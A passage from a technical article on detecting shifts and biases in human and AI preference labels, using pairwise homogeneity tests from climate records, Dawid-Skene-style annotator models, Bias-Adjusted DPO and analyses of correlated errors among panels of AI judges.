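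In one of Tuomenvirta's examples, observers at two stations 8 km apart in Hattula, in southern Finland, estimated the cloud cover of mostly the same sky for decades. Their yearly averages had a correlation of −0.16, but the year-to-year changes in those averages had a correlation of 0.84. So the observers responded similarly to the same clouds, but the levels of their estimates shifted, probably when one observer replaced another. The two series alone don't show whose level was right.

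Each source's own share can provide evidence that the differences between sources do not. When C, D and E shift in week 11, their shares rise from 60% to 68% while A's and B's stay at 60%. A and B could be the ones that shifted only if the material changed by 8 points that week and both acquired an opposite bias of the same size. A developer who knows that the mix of prompts and AI models stayed the same can rule this out, but without that knowledge, the flat shares are only weak evidence that A and B did not shift.

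If all five sources shift together, comparing them in pairs shows no break, just as when every weather station changes on the same date. Finnish climate scientists corrected for known nationwide changes of instrument and method before they compared any stations. Label buyers also need outside information, which a later section on shared bias covers.

### How many shared pairs a week

The number of shared pairs determines how small a shift the test can find. These figures are again for 20 weeks, 30% disagreement and a shift after week 10. The last column gives the smallest shift whose expected statistic reaches 7.09.

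| Shared pairs a week | Noise in a weekly difference | Expected statistic for an 8-point shift | Shift that just reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 points | 4.2 | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 7.0 | 8.1 points |
| 200 | 3.9 points | 10.3 | 5.7 points |
| 400 | 2.7 points | 13.6 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 16.8 | 2.6 points |

A shift right at the threshold has about an even chance of being detected in any one pair of sources, so a developer should set the threshold somewhat below the smallest shift that matters. Halving the detectable shift requires four times as many shared pairs. Sources that disagree less need fewer shared pairs, and at 15% disagreement half as many would be enough.

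A source with few labels will often pass the test because its data are noisy, so a small contractor with no detected shift may be no more consistent than a large one with two. Noise had a similar effect in European weather records from 1946 to 1999. In *Homogeneity of 20th Century European Daily Temperature and Precipitation Series*, Wijngaard, Klein Tank and Können (2003) tested these records one station at a time because the stations were too far apart to compare. They classed 61% of the temperature series as doubtful or suspect but only 13% of the precipitation series, which they attribute to precipitation's high variability hiding all but the largest breaks.

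A developer who tests deliveries as they arrive is about as likely as not to detect the shift after two biased weeks, and fairly likely to detect it after four. After week 12, the second biased week, the expected statistic for C's pairs is 6.5 and the threshold for 12 readings is 6.07. After week 14, the expected statistic is 8.9 and the threshold is 6.40. Repeating the test every week also raises the chance of a false alarm.

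Breaks near either end of a series need particular caution. Tuomenvirta explains that a few unusually high or low values there can produce a large test statistic. For Finnish records, he disregarded results from the first and last five years. Label buyers can't ignore the latest weeks, since they can still act on those, but they can treat a break in the last two weeks as provisional until another delivery arrives. The first weeks often contain calibration batches, when annotators are still learning the task, so a real difference there may not persist in later work.

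### When noise chooses the dates

An algorithm can miss a weak shift or, worse, report breaks in the wrong places. Lindau and Venema (2018), in *The joint influence of break and noise variance*, created 1,000 artificial difference series with 100 values and seven breaks each. They measured difficulty by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the standard deviation of the step pattern divided by that of the noise. At a ratio of one half, they used an algorithm to search for the break dates that explained the most variance, with a penalty for each additional break.

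The series were artificial, so the true step pattern was known. Error was measured as the mean squared difference between the estimated and true patterns, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from assuming no breaks. The optimized dates scored 0.716 and seven random dates scored 0.758, so the search was barely better than picking dates at random.

Their formulas explain why. At a ratio of one half, the steps supply 20% of the total variance and noise supplies the other 80%. The seven correct dates explain all of the step variance and, by chance, about 7% of the noise, which comes to 26% of the total. Seven dates chosen to fit the noise explain about 31% of the noise. They also explain about half of the step variance, because even badly placed cuts separate some stretches with different levels. That comes to 35% of the total, so the algorithm chooses the wrong dates. At a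 ratio of 1, the correct dates explain 54% of the total and the wrong ones 40%, so it chooses the correct dates.

A stricter penalty didn't help. When Lindau and Venema made it 1.5 times as large, the error rose to 0.822, because the algorithm more often reported no breaks and its remaining answers were no more accurate. Requiring it to place the true number of breaks, seven, raised the error to 1.278, more than if it had done nothing. The failure was not visible in the output, because the misplaced breaks often passed as significant.

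The ratio translates into labels as follows. A single 8-point shift halfway through a series puts the readings 4 points above or below their average, so the standard deviation of its step pattern is 4 points. With 30% disagreement, these are the shared pairs needed each week:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Error with 100 readings | Pairs a week, step pattern of 4 points | Pairs a week, step pattern of 2 points |
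|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.716 | 47 | 188 |
| 1.0 | 0.212 | 188 | 750 |
| 1.5 | 0.093 | 422 | 1,688 |

The main example has a ratio of about 1.5, which would fall to about 0.5 with 50 pairs a week, the level at which the search failed. But finding one shift in 20 weeks is simpler than finding seven in 100, and Lindau and Venema cite an earlier comparison in which tests for a single break performed better at low ratios than searches for many. The error figures are therefore a reason for caution with long records that contain several shifts, not a prediction of how the five-source test would perform.

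When the ratio is low, a developer may correctly conclude that the relationship between two sources changed but be wrong about when. Looking up what happened in the reported week would then suggest a false cause.

Lindau and Venema recommend estimating the ratio before searching for breaks. This is easier for labels than for temperatures, because the variance formula gives the expected noise. If the weekly differences between two sources have a variance of 23.5 squared points and the formula predicts 7.5, the remaining 16 must come from something else, which gives a ratio of $\sqrt{16/7.5} \approx 1.5$. Some of that 16 may be drift, or extra noise from items that share a prompt, so 16 is an upper estimate of what the steps contribute.

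### Pooling weeks

Combining noisy weeks makes each reading more precise but leaves fewer readings, and the two effects nearly cancel. Lindau and Venema found an error of 0.097 for 1,200 monthly values at a ratio of 0.5, and 0.093 for 100 yearly values at a ratio of 1.5. These are roughly the same data at two resolutions, because averaging twelve months into a year raises the ratio by a factor of about 3.4.

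The five-source example behaves the same way, here with five working days to the week:

| Length of each reading | Readings | Pairs in each | Expected statistic | 5% threshold | Shift that just reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100 | 80 | 29.9 | 9.17 | 3.9 points |
| Week | 20 | 400 | 13.6 | 7.09 | 4.1 points |
| Fortnight | 10 | 800 | 8.1 | 5.64 | 4.4 points |

Pooling labels over longer periods evens out deliveries of different sizes and reduces the false alarms that arise when one topic affects several days in a row, but it can't replace collecting more labels. It also makes the date of a shift less precise. A shift in the middle of a two-week period produces one reading between the old and new levels, which can make a sudden change look gradual. Published thresholds start at ten readings, so 20 weeks pooled into four-week blocks would give only five readings, too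 few to test this way.

Weekly readings are a reasonable default when contractors deliver weekly. If the records allow daily readings, they are useful mainly for narrowing down the date of a break that a weekly test has found.

### Drifts and temporary shifts

A source can also change gradually, for example as new annotators replace old ones a few at a time. If C's share rose by 0.8 points every week instead of jumping, its average over the second ten weeks would again be 8 points higher than over the first ten. The expected statistic would be 11.1, so the homogeneity test would indicate a break even though the rise was steady.

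Fitting several shapes to the series and comparing their Bayesian information criterion, as Menne and Williams do, can separate the two cases. The lowest value wins:

| What C does | Flat line | Steady slope | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 8 points | 66.1 | 54.8 | 49.3 |
| Jumps by 5 points | 55.4 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Rises by 0.8 points a week | 70.2 | 46.3 | 60.0 |

These are the values for typical noise. The 8-point jump is clearly a step and the steady rise is clearly a slope, but the two shapes fit the 5-point jump almost equally well, and slightly less favorable noise would reverse their order.

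A label buyer shouldn't discard a suspected break when a slope fits best, although the pairwise algorithm does, because a contractor that drifts by 15 points ends up more biased than one that jumps by 8. The shape is mainly useful for finding the cause. A step suggests looking for an event in that week, and a slope suggests looking at turnover or habits.

Statistical tests may not show whether a shift was gradual or sudden, even in a well-documented case. Photographs of the weather station at Lapinjärvi in Finland show a spruce fence, bushes and apple trees growing around the instruments between 1955 and 1978. The shelter from the wind let the rain gauge catch about 15% more, and the shade lowered the average temperature by about 0.2 °C. Tuomenvirta used a homogeneity test designed for gradual change, but reports that the ordinary single-step version would have worked almost as well. A gradual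 change can also be hard to distinguish from several small steps in the same direction.

Temporary shifts create the opposite problem. Suppose C rises by 8 points in week 8 and returns to normal after week 13, perhaps because a supervisor gave bad advice and then withdrew it. Wherever the test divides the series, both parts contain normal weeks, so the expected statistic is only about 3.0 even at the dates when the shift starts and ends. Rienzner and Ieva describe a companion test for a rise and an equal fall together, and recommend using it alongside the ordinary one.

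The weather station at Kuopio, also in Finland, moved up a hill in 1924 and back down to the town in 1951. On the whole record of daily maximum temperatures, the ordinary test gave a value of 25.4, at the first move. When Tuomenvirta tested only the years from 1924 on, the test gave 59.5, at the second move. The years before 1924 had partly hidden this larger signal. Because of cases like this, the pairwise algorithm tests each part of a series again after it finds a break.

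### Dates known in advance

The threshold of 7.09 is high because the test tries 19 possible dates and keeps the best one. If the developer knows that C received new instructions at the start of week 11, the test only has to try that date. Tuomenvirta notes that an ordinary t-test, which compares two averages, would be enough if all the dates were known. On the scale of the homogeneity statistic, knowing the date lowers the 5% threshold from 7.09 to about 4. With 400 pairs a week, the smallest shift that reaches the threshold then falls from 4.1 points to 2.7. If the date were unknown, a 2.7-point shift would reach the threshold only with more than twice as many labels.

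This holds only if the developer chooses the date before looking at the readings. Most projects have enough events that one is likely to fall near any break. If the records list four events in 20 weeks, and the developer accepts a match in the week of an event or the week before or after it, the events can cover 12 of the 20 weeks. A false break then has up to a 60% chance of matching an event.

Menne and Williams deal with this by first searching for breaks without using any known dates, then adding the recorded changes, some of which may be too small for the search to find. Tuomenvirta at first corrected a break only if the station's history supported it, but this was too strict because the histories were incomplete. He then accepted a weaker result, at the 10% level, when the records supported the break, which lowers the test's threshold from 7.09 to 6.07 for 20 readings.

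Records can also be wrong. Tuomenvirta mentions a rain gauge that nobody moved despite instructions to do so. A contractor may receive new labelling instructions in week 11 and start using them in week 13, or never. A test at the recorded date would then understate the change or miss it, which is another reason to run the open search as well.

### False alarms across many pairs and attributes

Testing several attributes helps because a change may be visible in one and absent from another. Between 1948 and 1959, the weather station at Eelde in the Netherlands got a ventilated instrument hut, moved from the city to the airport and had its sensor lowered. Wijngaard and colleagues found hardly any trace of these changes in the yearly average temperature, but the gap between daily highs and lows widened by about 1 °C. Similarly, a contractor's average score could stay level while its annotators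 began to reward length and penalize something else.

The drawback is more false alarms. Five sources form ten pairs, so comparing each pair on ten attributes takes 100 tests, and about five of them will exceed the 5% threshold even if nothing has changed. The counting rule filters out many of these, because a single false break adds only one to the count of each source in the pair, and the procedure names a source only if its count is at least two. Some false alarms still get through, because a few unusual weeks at one source affect all four of its comparisons and can raise its count to two or more.

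In Menne and Williams's simulations without breaks, the pairwise algorithm wrongly flagged 0.5% of stations. If that rate held for labels, testing 50 combinations of source and attribute would give about a 22% chance of wrongly naming at least one source. The false-flag rate may be higher with fewer neighbours and shorter series.

A stricter threshold is practical when there are plenty of labels. The 1% threshold for 20 readings is 9.11, which raises the shift needed to reach it from 4.1 to 5.0 points. C's expected 13.6 is still well above it. To hold the chance of any false break among 100 tests to 5%, each test would need a level of about 0.05%. Rienzner and Ieva calculated thresholds for levels down to 0.01%, which covers tests this strict.

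Several attributes often break together at one source, but this is weaker confirmation of a shift than it seems because attributes can be correlated. Responses with lists tend to be longer, so a contractor that starts to favour length will also appear to favour lists. A developer can check this by measuring the preference for lists using only pairs of similar length. If the break disappears in those pairs, the contractor probably began to favour only length. If it remains about as large, the contractor has begun to favour lists as well.

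## Statistical models of annotator error and how they compare

Unlike comparisons between neighbours, annotator models estimate which answers were right, along with each annotator's error rates. Most of them build on a model that Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The model was meant for medical records, where several doctors may write down different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

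### Dawid and Skene's model

Take pairs of responses in which one response is clearly longer. Each pair has a hidden true label, "longer" or "shorter", for the response that better meets the instructions. Each annotator has a table of error rates, for example:

| Better response | Annotator chooses the longer | Annotator chooses the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| The longer | 95% | 5% |
| The shorter | 60% | 40% |

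This annotator favors longer responses, and the table shows this more clearly than an overall accuracy would. It also shows how strongly each choice counts as evidence. Choosing the longer response multiplies the odds that it is better by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while choosing the shorter response multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A biased annotator's labels can therefore still be useful, unless the two rows of the table are identical, in which case the annotator's choice doesn't depend on which response is better.

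In general, let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{jkl}$ the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label $l$ when the true label is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave item $i$, the probability of all the recorded labels is

$$\prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make this as large as possible. Counting would be enough if the true labels were known. Because they aren't, Dawid and Skene used the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

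**1. Estimate the true labels from the error rates.** The probability $T_{ik}$ that item $i$ has the true label $k$ follows from Bayes's rule:

$$T_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

**2. Estimate the error rates from the true labels.** With $I$ items in total,

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_{i} T_{ik}}$$

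where both sums in the formula for $\theta_{jkl}$ cover only the items that annotator $j$ labelled. A pair with an 80% chance of "longer" counts as 0.8 of a longer pair and 0.2 of a shorter one.

The algorithm starts from a guess, such as equal accuracy for all annotators, and repeats the steps until the estimates stop changing. Each round raises or maintains the probability of the recorded labels under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so it is worth trying several starting points.

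Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which step 1 overturns a majority vote. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, which is the true label of 80% of items. The first two annotators choose category 1 fairly often even when it is wrong (40% and 30% of the time), while the third rarely misses it. The two products are

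$$0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$$

so category 1 has only an 11% chance of being right, despite winning the vote.

Each attribute needs its own coding, as it does when comparing neighbours. If the categories are "first response" and "second response", a bias towards longer responses would look like ordinary error.

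### Three votes against two

Suppose annotators A, B and C choose the longer response and D and E choose the shorter. If everyone has an accuracy of 0.8, and each kind of response is better equally often, the first estimate gives odds of

$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2^2}{0.2^3 \times 0.8^2} = 4$$

to 1 that the longer response is better. What happens in later rounds depends on the rest of the labels. Consider two constructed datasets in which A, B and C lean towards length.

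In one case, a single feature misleads annotators A, B and C on the same pairs. Out of 100 pairs, all five annotators correctly choose the longer response in 30 and the shorter in another 30. In the other 40, the longer response is polished but wrong. A, B and C choose it, and D and E correctly choose the shorter one.

In the other dataset, A, B and C err independently on any given pair. Each chooses the longer response 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it isn't. D and E are right 90% of the time. The longer response is better in half the pairs, and the dataset is large enough that chance variation doesn't matter.

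These are the odds for a pair on which A, B and C choose the longer response and D and E the shorter:

| Estimate | A, B and C misled together | A, B and C err separately |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to 1 for the longer | 4 to 1 for the longer |
| Second | 46 to 1 for the longer | 1.1 to 1 for the longer |
| Third | Over 30,000 to 1 for the longer | 2.3 to 1 for the shorter |
| Final | Practically certain for the longer | 20 to 1 for the shorter |

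When the same feature misleads A, B and C, the model starts by assigning a probability of 0.8 that the longer response is better in each of the 40 disputed pairs. From these probabilities, it estimates that A, B and C chose the longer response nearly every time it was better, and that D and E did so only 48% of the time. It therefore gives D's and E's votes little weight in the next round, which raises the majority's estimated accuracy further. The model ends up rating A, B and C 100% accurate and D and E 60% accurate, when the reverse is true.

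Neither a better starting point nor more pairs of the same kind would help, because the model treats joint errors as coincidences. If A, B and C are wrong, three annotators erred by chance on the same 40 disputed pairs, whereas if D and E are wrong, only two did. The wrong solution, in which D and E erred, therefore fits better. The five-source example failed in the same way, where counting breaks led to the conclusion that A and B had shifted when in fact C, D and E had shifted together.

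When A, B and C make errors independently, they often disagree with one another on pairs where the shorter response is better, while D and E mostly agree. These patterns show that a vote for the longer response from A, B or C is weak evidence, so the model overturns the majority when those three choose the longer response and D and E choose the shorter one. This is the right decision, because the shorter response is better in about 20 of every 21 such votes.

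### Why the error rates rest on an assumption

*Conditional independence* means that, once an item's true label is fixed, one annotator's answer gives no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. If it holds and the annotators err on different pairs, the model can measure a bias that all five have, which comparing neighbours can't do.

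The assumption that annotators err independently is rarely safe for biases about an attribute. Extra length is more persuasive in some responses than in others, so annotators who favour length will tend to go wrong on the same pairs. Difficult items have a similar effect. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. When errors coincide, the model's estimated labels include part of the shared error, and its estimated error rates are too low for the annotators who share it and too high for the rest.

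A developer can partly check the assumption by comparing how often two annotators err on the same item with how often the fitted model predicts they will. In the example with the misleading feature, the model labels 70 pairs "longer" and predicts that D and E will both choose the shorter response on about 23 of them, but they do so on 40. The mismatch shows that some annotators' errors are linked, but it is equally consistent with a shared error by A, B and C or by D and E.

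The check also needs enough annotators. With two categories, each annotator has two unknown error rates, and the share of "longer" pairs is also unknown:

| Annotators | Unknown quantities | Independent frequencies in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Two annotators are too few to fit the model without outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two AI systems classify comments in computer code. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and made the mild assumption that the systems are usually right. With three annotators, the model can fit almost any data, so a good fit is not evidence that the errors are independent.

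Estimating annotators' error rates takes more data for scores than for choices between two options. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model has $K(K-1)$ free error rates per annotator for $K$ categories, or 20 for a five-point scale. An annotator with 184 judgements, the average in the MultiPref dataset, would have about nine labels per error rate. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) points out that the EM algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. It describes Bayesian versions that avoid this, including one that pulls the estimates for annotators with few labels towards the group's average.

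The model also depends on the assumption that annotators are usually right, because swapping "longer" and "shorter" in every true label, and swapping the rows of every error table to match, leaves the probability of the recorded labels unchanged. Starting from a majority vote normally selects the version in which most annotators are better than chance. Pullin and colleagues build the assumption in by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary labels per true category, 60% of them correct. Neither approach helps if most annotators consistently get the labels backwards.

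### Later models

#### Item difficulty

GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, gives each item its own difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set the probability that annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's skill and $\beta_j$ is how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta = 1$ and 62% of the time on one with $\beta = 0.25$. The EM algorithm estimates skills, difficulties and true labels together.

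In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but majority voting could be wrong that often only if most annotators were bad, so the ratio is probably printed backwards. When labelling 160 photographs of smiles as showing real enjoyment or not, GLAD matched two certified experts 78% of the time, against 72% for majority voting.

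GLAD has two drawbacks for detecting bias. It represents each annotator's skill as a single number, so it can't distinguish an annotator who wrongly favours long responses from one who wrongly favours short ones. It also never gives an annotator with positive skill less than a 50% chance of labelling an item correctly, however hard the item is. A pair that misleads most competent annotators therefore doesn't fit the model, and GLAD will usually give it the wrong label. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds item-level terms for how sharply an item separates skilled from unskilled annotators and how easy it is to guess.

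#### Rater severity

The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more strictly than others. In its simplest form, the log-odds that rater $j$ gives response $i$ the score $k$ rather than $k-1$ are

$$\ln\frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij,k-1}} = q_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the response, $s_j$ the severity of the rater and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching score $k$. If an average rater passes a response 70% of the time, a rater with severity 0.5 passes it 59% of the time.

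Severity describes a rater's constant tendency to score high or low, which makes the model a natural choice for evaluation scores. But adding 1 to every quality and every severity changes none of the probabilities, so analysts usually fix the average severity at zero. If all raters are equally lenient, their leniency then appears as higher estimated response quality.

#### Pairwise comparisons

Crowd-BT, published in 2013, adds annotator reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula. If that formula gives response 1 a probability $p$ of beating response 2, annotator $k$ chooses response 1 with probability

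$$\eta_k\, p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p)$$

A reliability $\eta_k$ of 1 means the annotator follows the scores, 0.5 means the choice is random, and 0 means the annotator reverses every preference. When $p = 0.8$, an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses response 1 in 74% of comparisons. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, Crowd-BT gives each response a score that applies to every comparison it appears in. Like GLAD, it can't represent an annotator's lean toward particular answers, because $\eta_k$ doesn't specify which answers the annotator favors.

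#### Error rates that change

All these models assume that an annotator's error rates are constant, and *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption explicitly for the Dawid-Skene model. In the five-source example, source C chooses the longer response 8 points more often from week 11 onward. A single error table for all 20 weeks would average this shift to about 4 points, which is too high for the first 10 weeks and too low for the last 10.

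Donmez and colleagues (2010) let each annotator's accuracy change by small random amounts over time, and Simpson and colleagues (2013) do the same for the annotator's whole table of error rates. The estimate for a given week then depends mostly on labels from around that week.

A running estimate that blends each new week with earlier ones suits gradual drift better than a sudden break. Suppose each new week contributes 20% of the current estimate and the older weeks contribute 80%. Three weeks after an 8-point jump, the estimate has risen by only 3.9 points ($8 \times (1 - 0.8^3)$). Giving recent weeks more weight makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier. A search for breaks assumes instead that error rates stay constant and then jump, so it gives a definite date to look up in the records.

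### Removing a declared bias during training

Most annotator models produce corrected labels, which a developer then uses for training. Bias-Adjusted DPO, by Ferrara and colleagues, instead estimates the annotators' biases while training the language model.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) is a way of training on preference labels without a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's probability since training began as that response's score. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected one $l$, the gap between their scores is

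$$u = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the two together. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded labels more probable. Like a reward model, it has no term for why an annotator chose a response.

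Bias-Adjusted DPO adds such a term for an attribute that the developer declares in advance:

$$P_k(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+\theta_k d)}}$$

The parameter $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias towards the attribute. The variable $d$ is 1 if only the preferred response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The size of each training update is proportional to $1-P_k$. If $\theta_k = 1$ and the two scores are equal, this factor is 0.27 for a label that agrees with the bias, 0.73 for one that goes against it, and the ordinary 0.50 when $d = 0$. The model thus learns more from an annotator who favours long responses when that annotator chooses a short one.

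Ferrara and colleagues tested this on their artificial dataset of responses signed with names, in which they had planted the annotators' biases. The table shows the probability that the trained model signs with the favoured kind of name. The two models have 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

| Model and attribute | Before training | DPO | Bias-Adjusted DPO | Share of shift removed |
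|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, woman's name | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| 0.5 billion, Black-coded name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| 8 billion, woman's name | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| 8 billion, Black-coded name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

These results come from a version with one bias parameter shared by all annotators. Giving each annotator a separate deviation from the average produced almost the same trained models, because the language model's training data doesn't include who made each label, so the model can only learn the average bias. The individual estimates are still useful for finding biased annotators, since their correlations with the planted biases were 0.95 and 0.98.

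On MultiPref, whose annotators are real people, ordinary DPO raised the smaller model's average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Bias-Adjusted DPO raised it to 335–341. For the larger model, the average rose from 310 to 378 with ordinary DPO and to 344–347 with the adjustment. The adjustment removed about half of the lengthening in both models.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so it is harder to judge whether half is the right amount. Ferrara and colleagues checked this using labels held out of training. A model that has absorbed the annotators' preference for length should predict their choices better when two responses differ in length than when they don't. With DPO, the smaller model was about 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length, and the larger model about 9. Bias-Adjusted DPO reduced these gaps to 0–2 and 3–5 points.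 An older method designed only for length removed 77–89% of the added tokens, but its gap was −4 points, which suggests that it had overcorrected.

The labels determine how annotators' biases differ from one another but not the level of bias they share, so the method needs other information to decide how much to remove. By default, Bias-Adjusted DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the original model's responses. This default suited the planted test because the original model used each kind of name about equally often, but it preserves any bias the original model already has.

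### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly have several AI models grade the same responses and combine the verdicts. This produces the kind of data that annotator models need, but recent tests suggest that AI judges badly violate the independence assumption.

A common measure is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

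In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges on three datasets about how short statements relate, such as whether one implies another. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

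Kohli also tested whether the Dawid-Skene model combines the verdicts better than a majority vote. The last column is the accuracy that a majority vote would reach if judges with the same error rates made their errors independently. RewardBench, the fourth dataset, consists of pairs of AI responses.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge | Majority vote with independent errors |
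|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The model made little difference, and on MNLI it did slightly worse than the vote. Some of the shared error had a clear direction. On MNLI, wrong "contradiction" labels made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. In the first three datasets, though, the "right" answer is the majority answer of 100 people, who may have biases of their own.

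Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, open-weight models. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A weaker model of a different kind may therefore be a good addition to a panel of AI judges.

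Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges share a weakness that the rest don't have, the measured average correlation can fall even as majority votes become less reliable. One of their remedies is to rank verdicts by how many supporting judges come from outside the vulnerable group. This requires identifying the group first, for example with a small set of trusted labels.

Other recent models include shared error explicitly. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden influences on the judges alongside the quality of the responses, then looks for attributes, such as length or style, that are associated with those influences. This drops the assumption that quality is the only thing the judges have in common. However, the votes alone aren't enough to identify which hidden influence is quality, so the model needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

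Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, get additional information by changing the conditions, such as by swapping the order of the two responses. Their model, which resembles the Rasch model, gives each judge a general tendency towards one side and adds terms for how each change affects the panel and each judge separately. They use it to rank verdicts by risk of error. In a test with 17 judges and pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between AI responses, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of pairs. The majority was wrong on 19.5% of the half that their method ranked safest, compared with 22.2% of the half that the Dawid-Skene model ranked safest.

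One verdict flagged as risky was unanimous but wrong, and the judges' preferences on that pair were unusually sensitive to the order of the responses. Voting under a single set of conditions could not have revealed this sensitivity. But changing the order would not reveal a preference for longer responses, because that preference stays the same in either order. Ba and colleagues say their model estimates the panel's consensus, not the truth.

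### Annotator models and neighbour comparison side by side

| | Annotator models | Neighbour comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | At least three annotators with overlapping items, or two and an anchor. Dates are optional. | Dated labels from several sources on the same or similar material. |
| Main assumptions | Errors are independent once the true label is fixed, annotators are usually right, and error rates are constant. | Changes in the material affect all sources alike, and the largest group that moves together is the sound one. |
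| Constant bias | Estimates its size and direction for each annotator. | Shows a gap between sources, but not which one is wrong. |
| Shift on a particular date | Averages it over the whole period, unless the model lets error rates change. | Estimates its date and size. |
| Naming the culprit | Gives each annotator an estimated error rate. | Names the source that breaks with the most neighbours. |
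| Same error in most sources | Can rate the majority accurate and the minority faulty. | Names the minority as the sources that shifted. |
| Same error in all sources | Takes the error for the truth. | Finds no break. |

Both methods detect bias most easily when only a minority of sources are biased. When most sources are biased but err on different items, an annotator model works better, as in the dataset where it overturned the majority vote. Neighbour comparison works better when a source changes abruptly. It also doesn't estimate the true labels, so correlated errors can't distort its estimate of how far two sources have diverged.

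### Combining the two

A developer can use neighbour comparison to find the breaks and then treat a source as a new annotator after each one. In the five-source example, C becomes two annotators, one for weeks 1–10 and one for weeks 11–20. These two have no items in common, but both share items with A, B, D and E, so the model can estimate an error table for each.

This can show whether C got worse. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. The same 8-point rise could then come about in very different ways:

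| Source C | Chooses the longer when it is better | Chooses the longer when the shorter is better | Chooses the longer overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–10 | 85% | 22.5% | 60% | 82% |
| Weeks 11–20, if it now over-values length | 85% | 42.5% | 68% | 74% |
| Weeks 11–20, if it now recognizes good long responses | 98% | 22.5% | 68% | 90% |

The last two rows have the same difference series but different error tables, which can distinguish the two explanations to the extent that the independence assumption holds.

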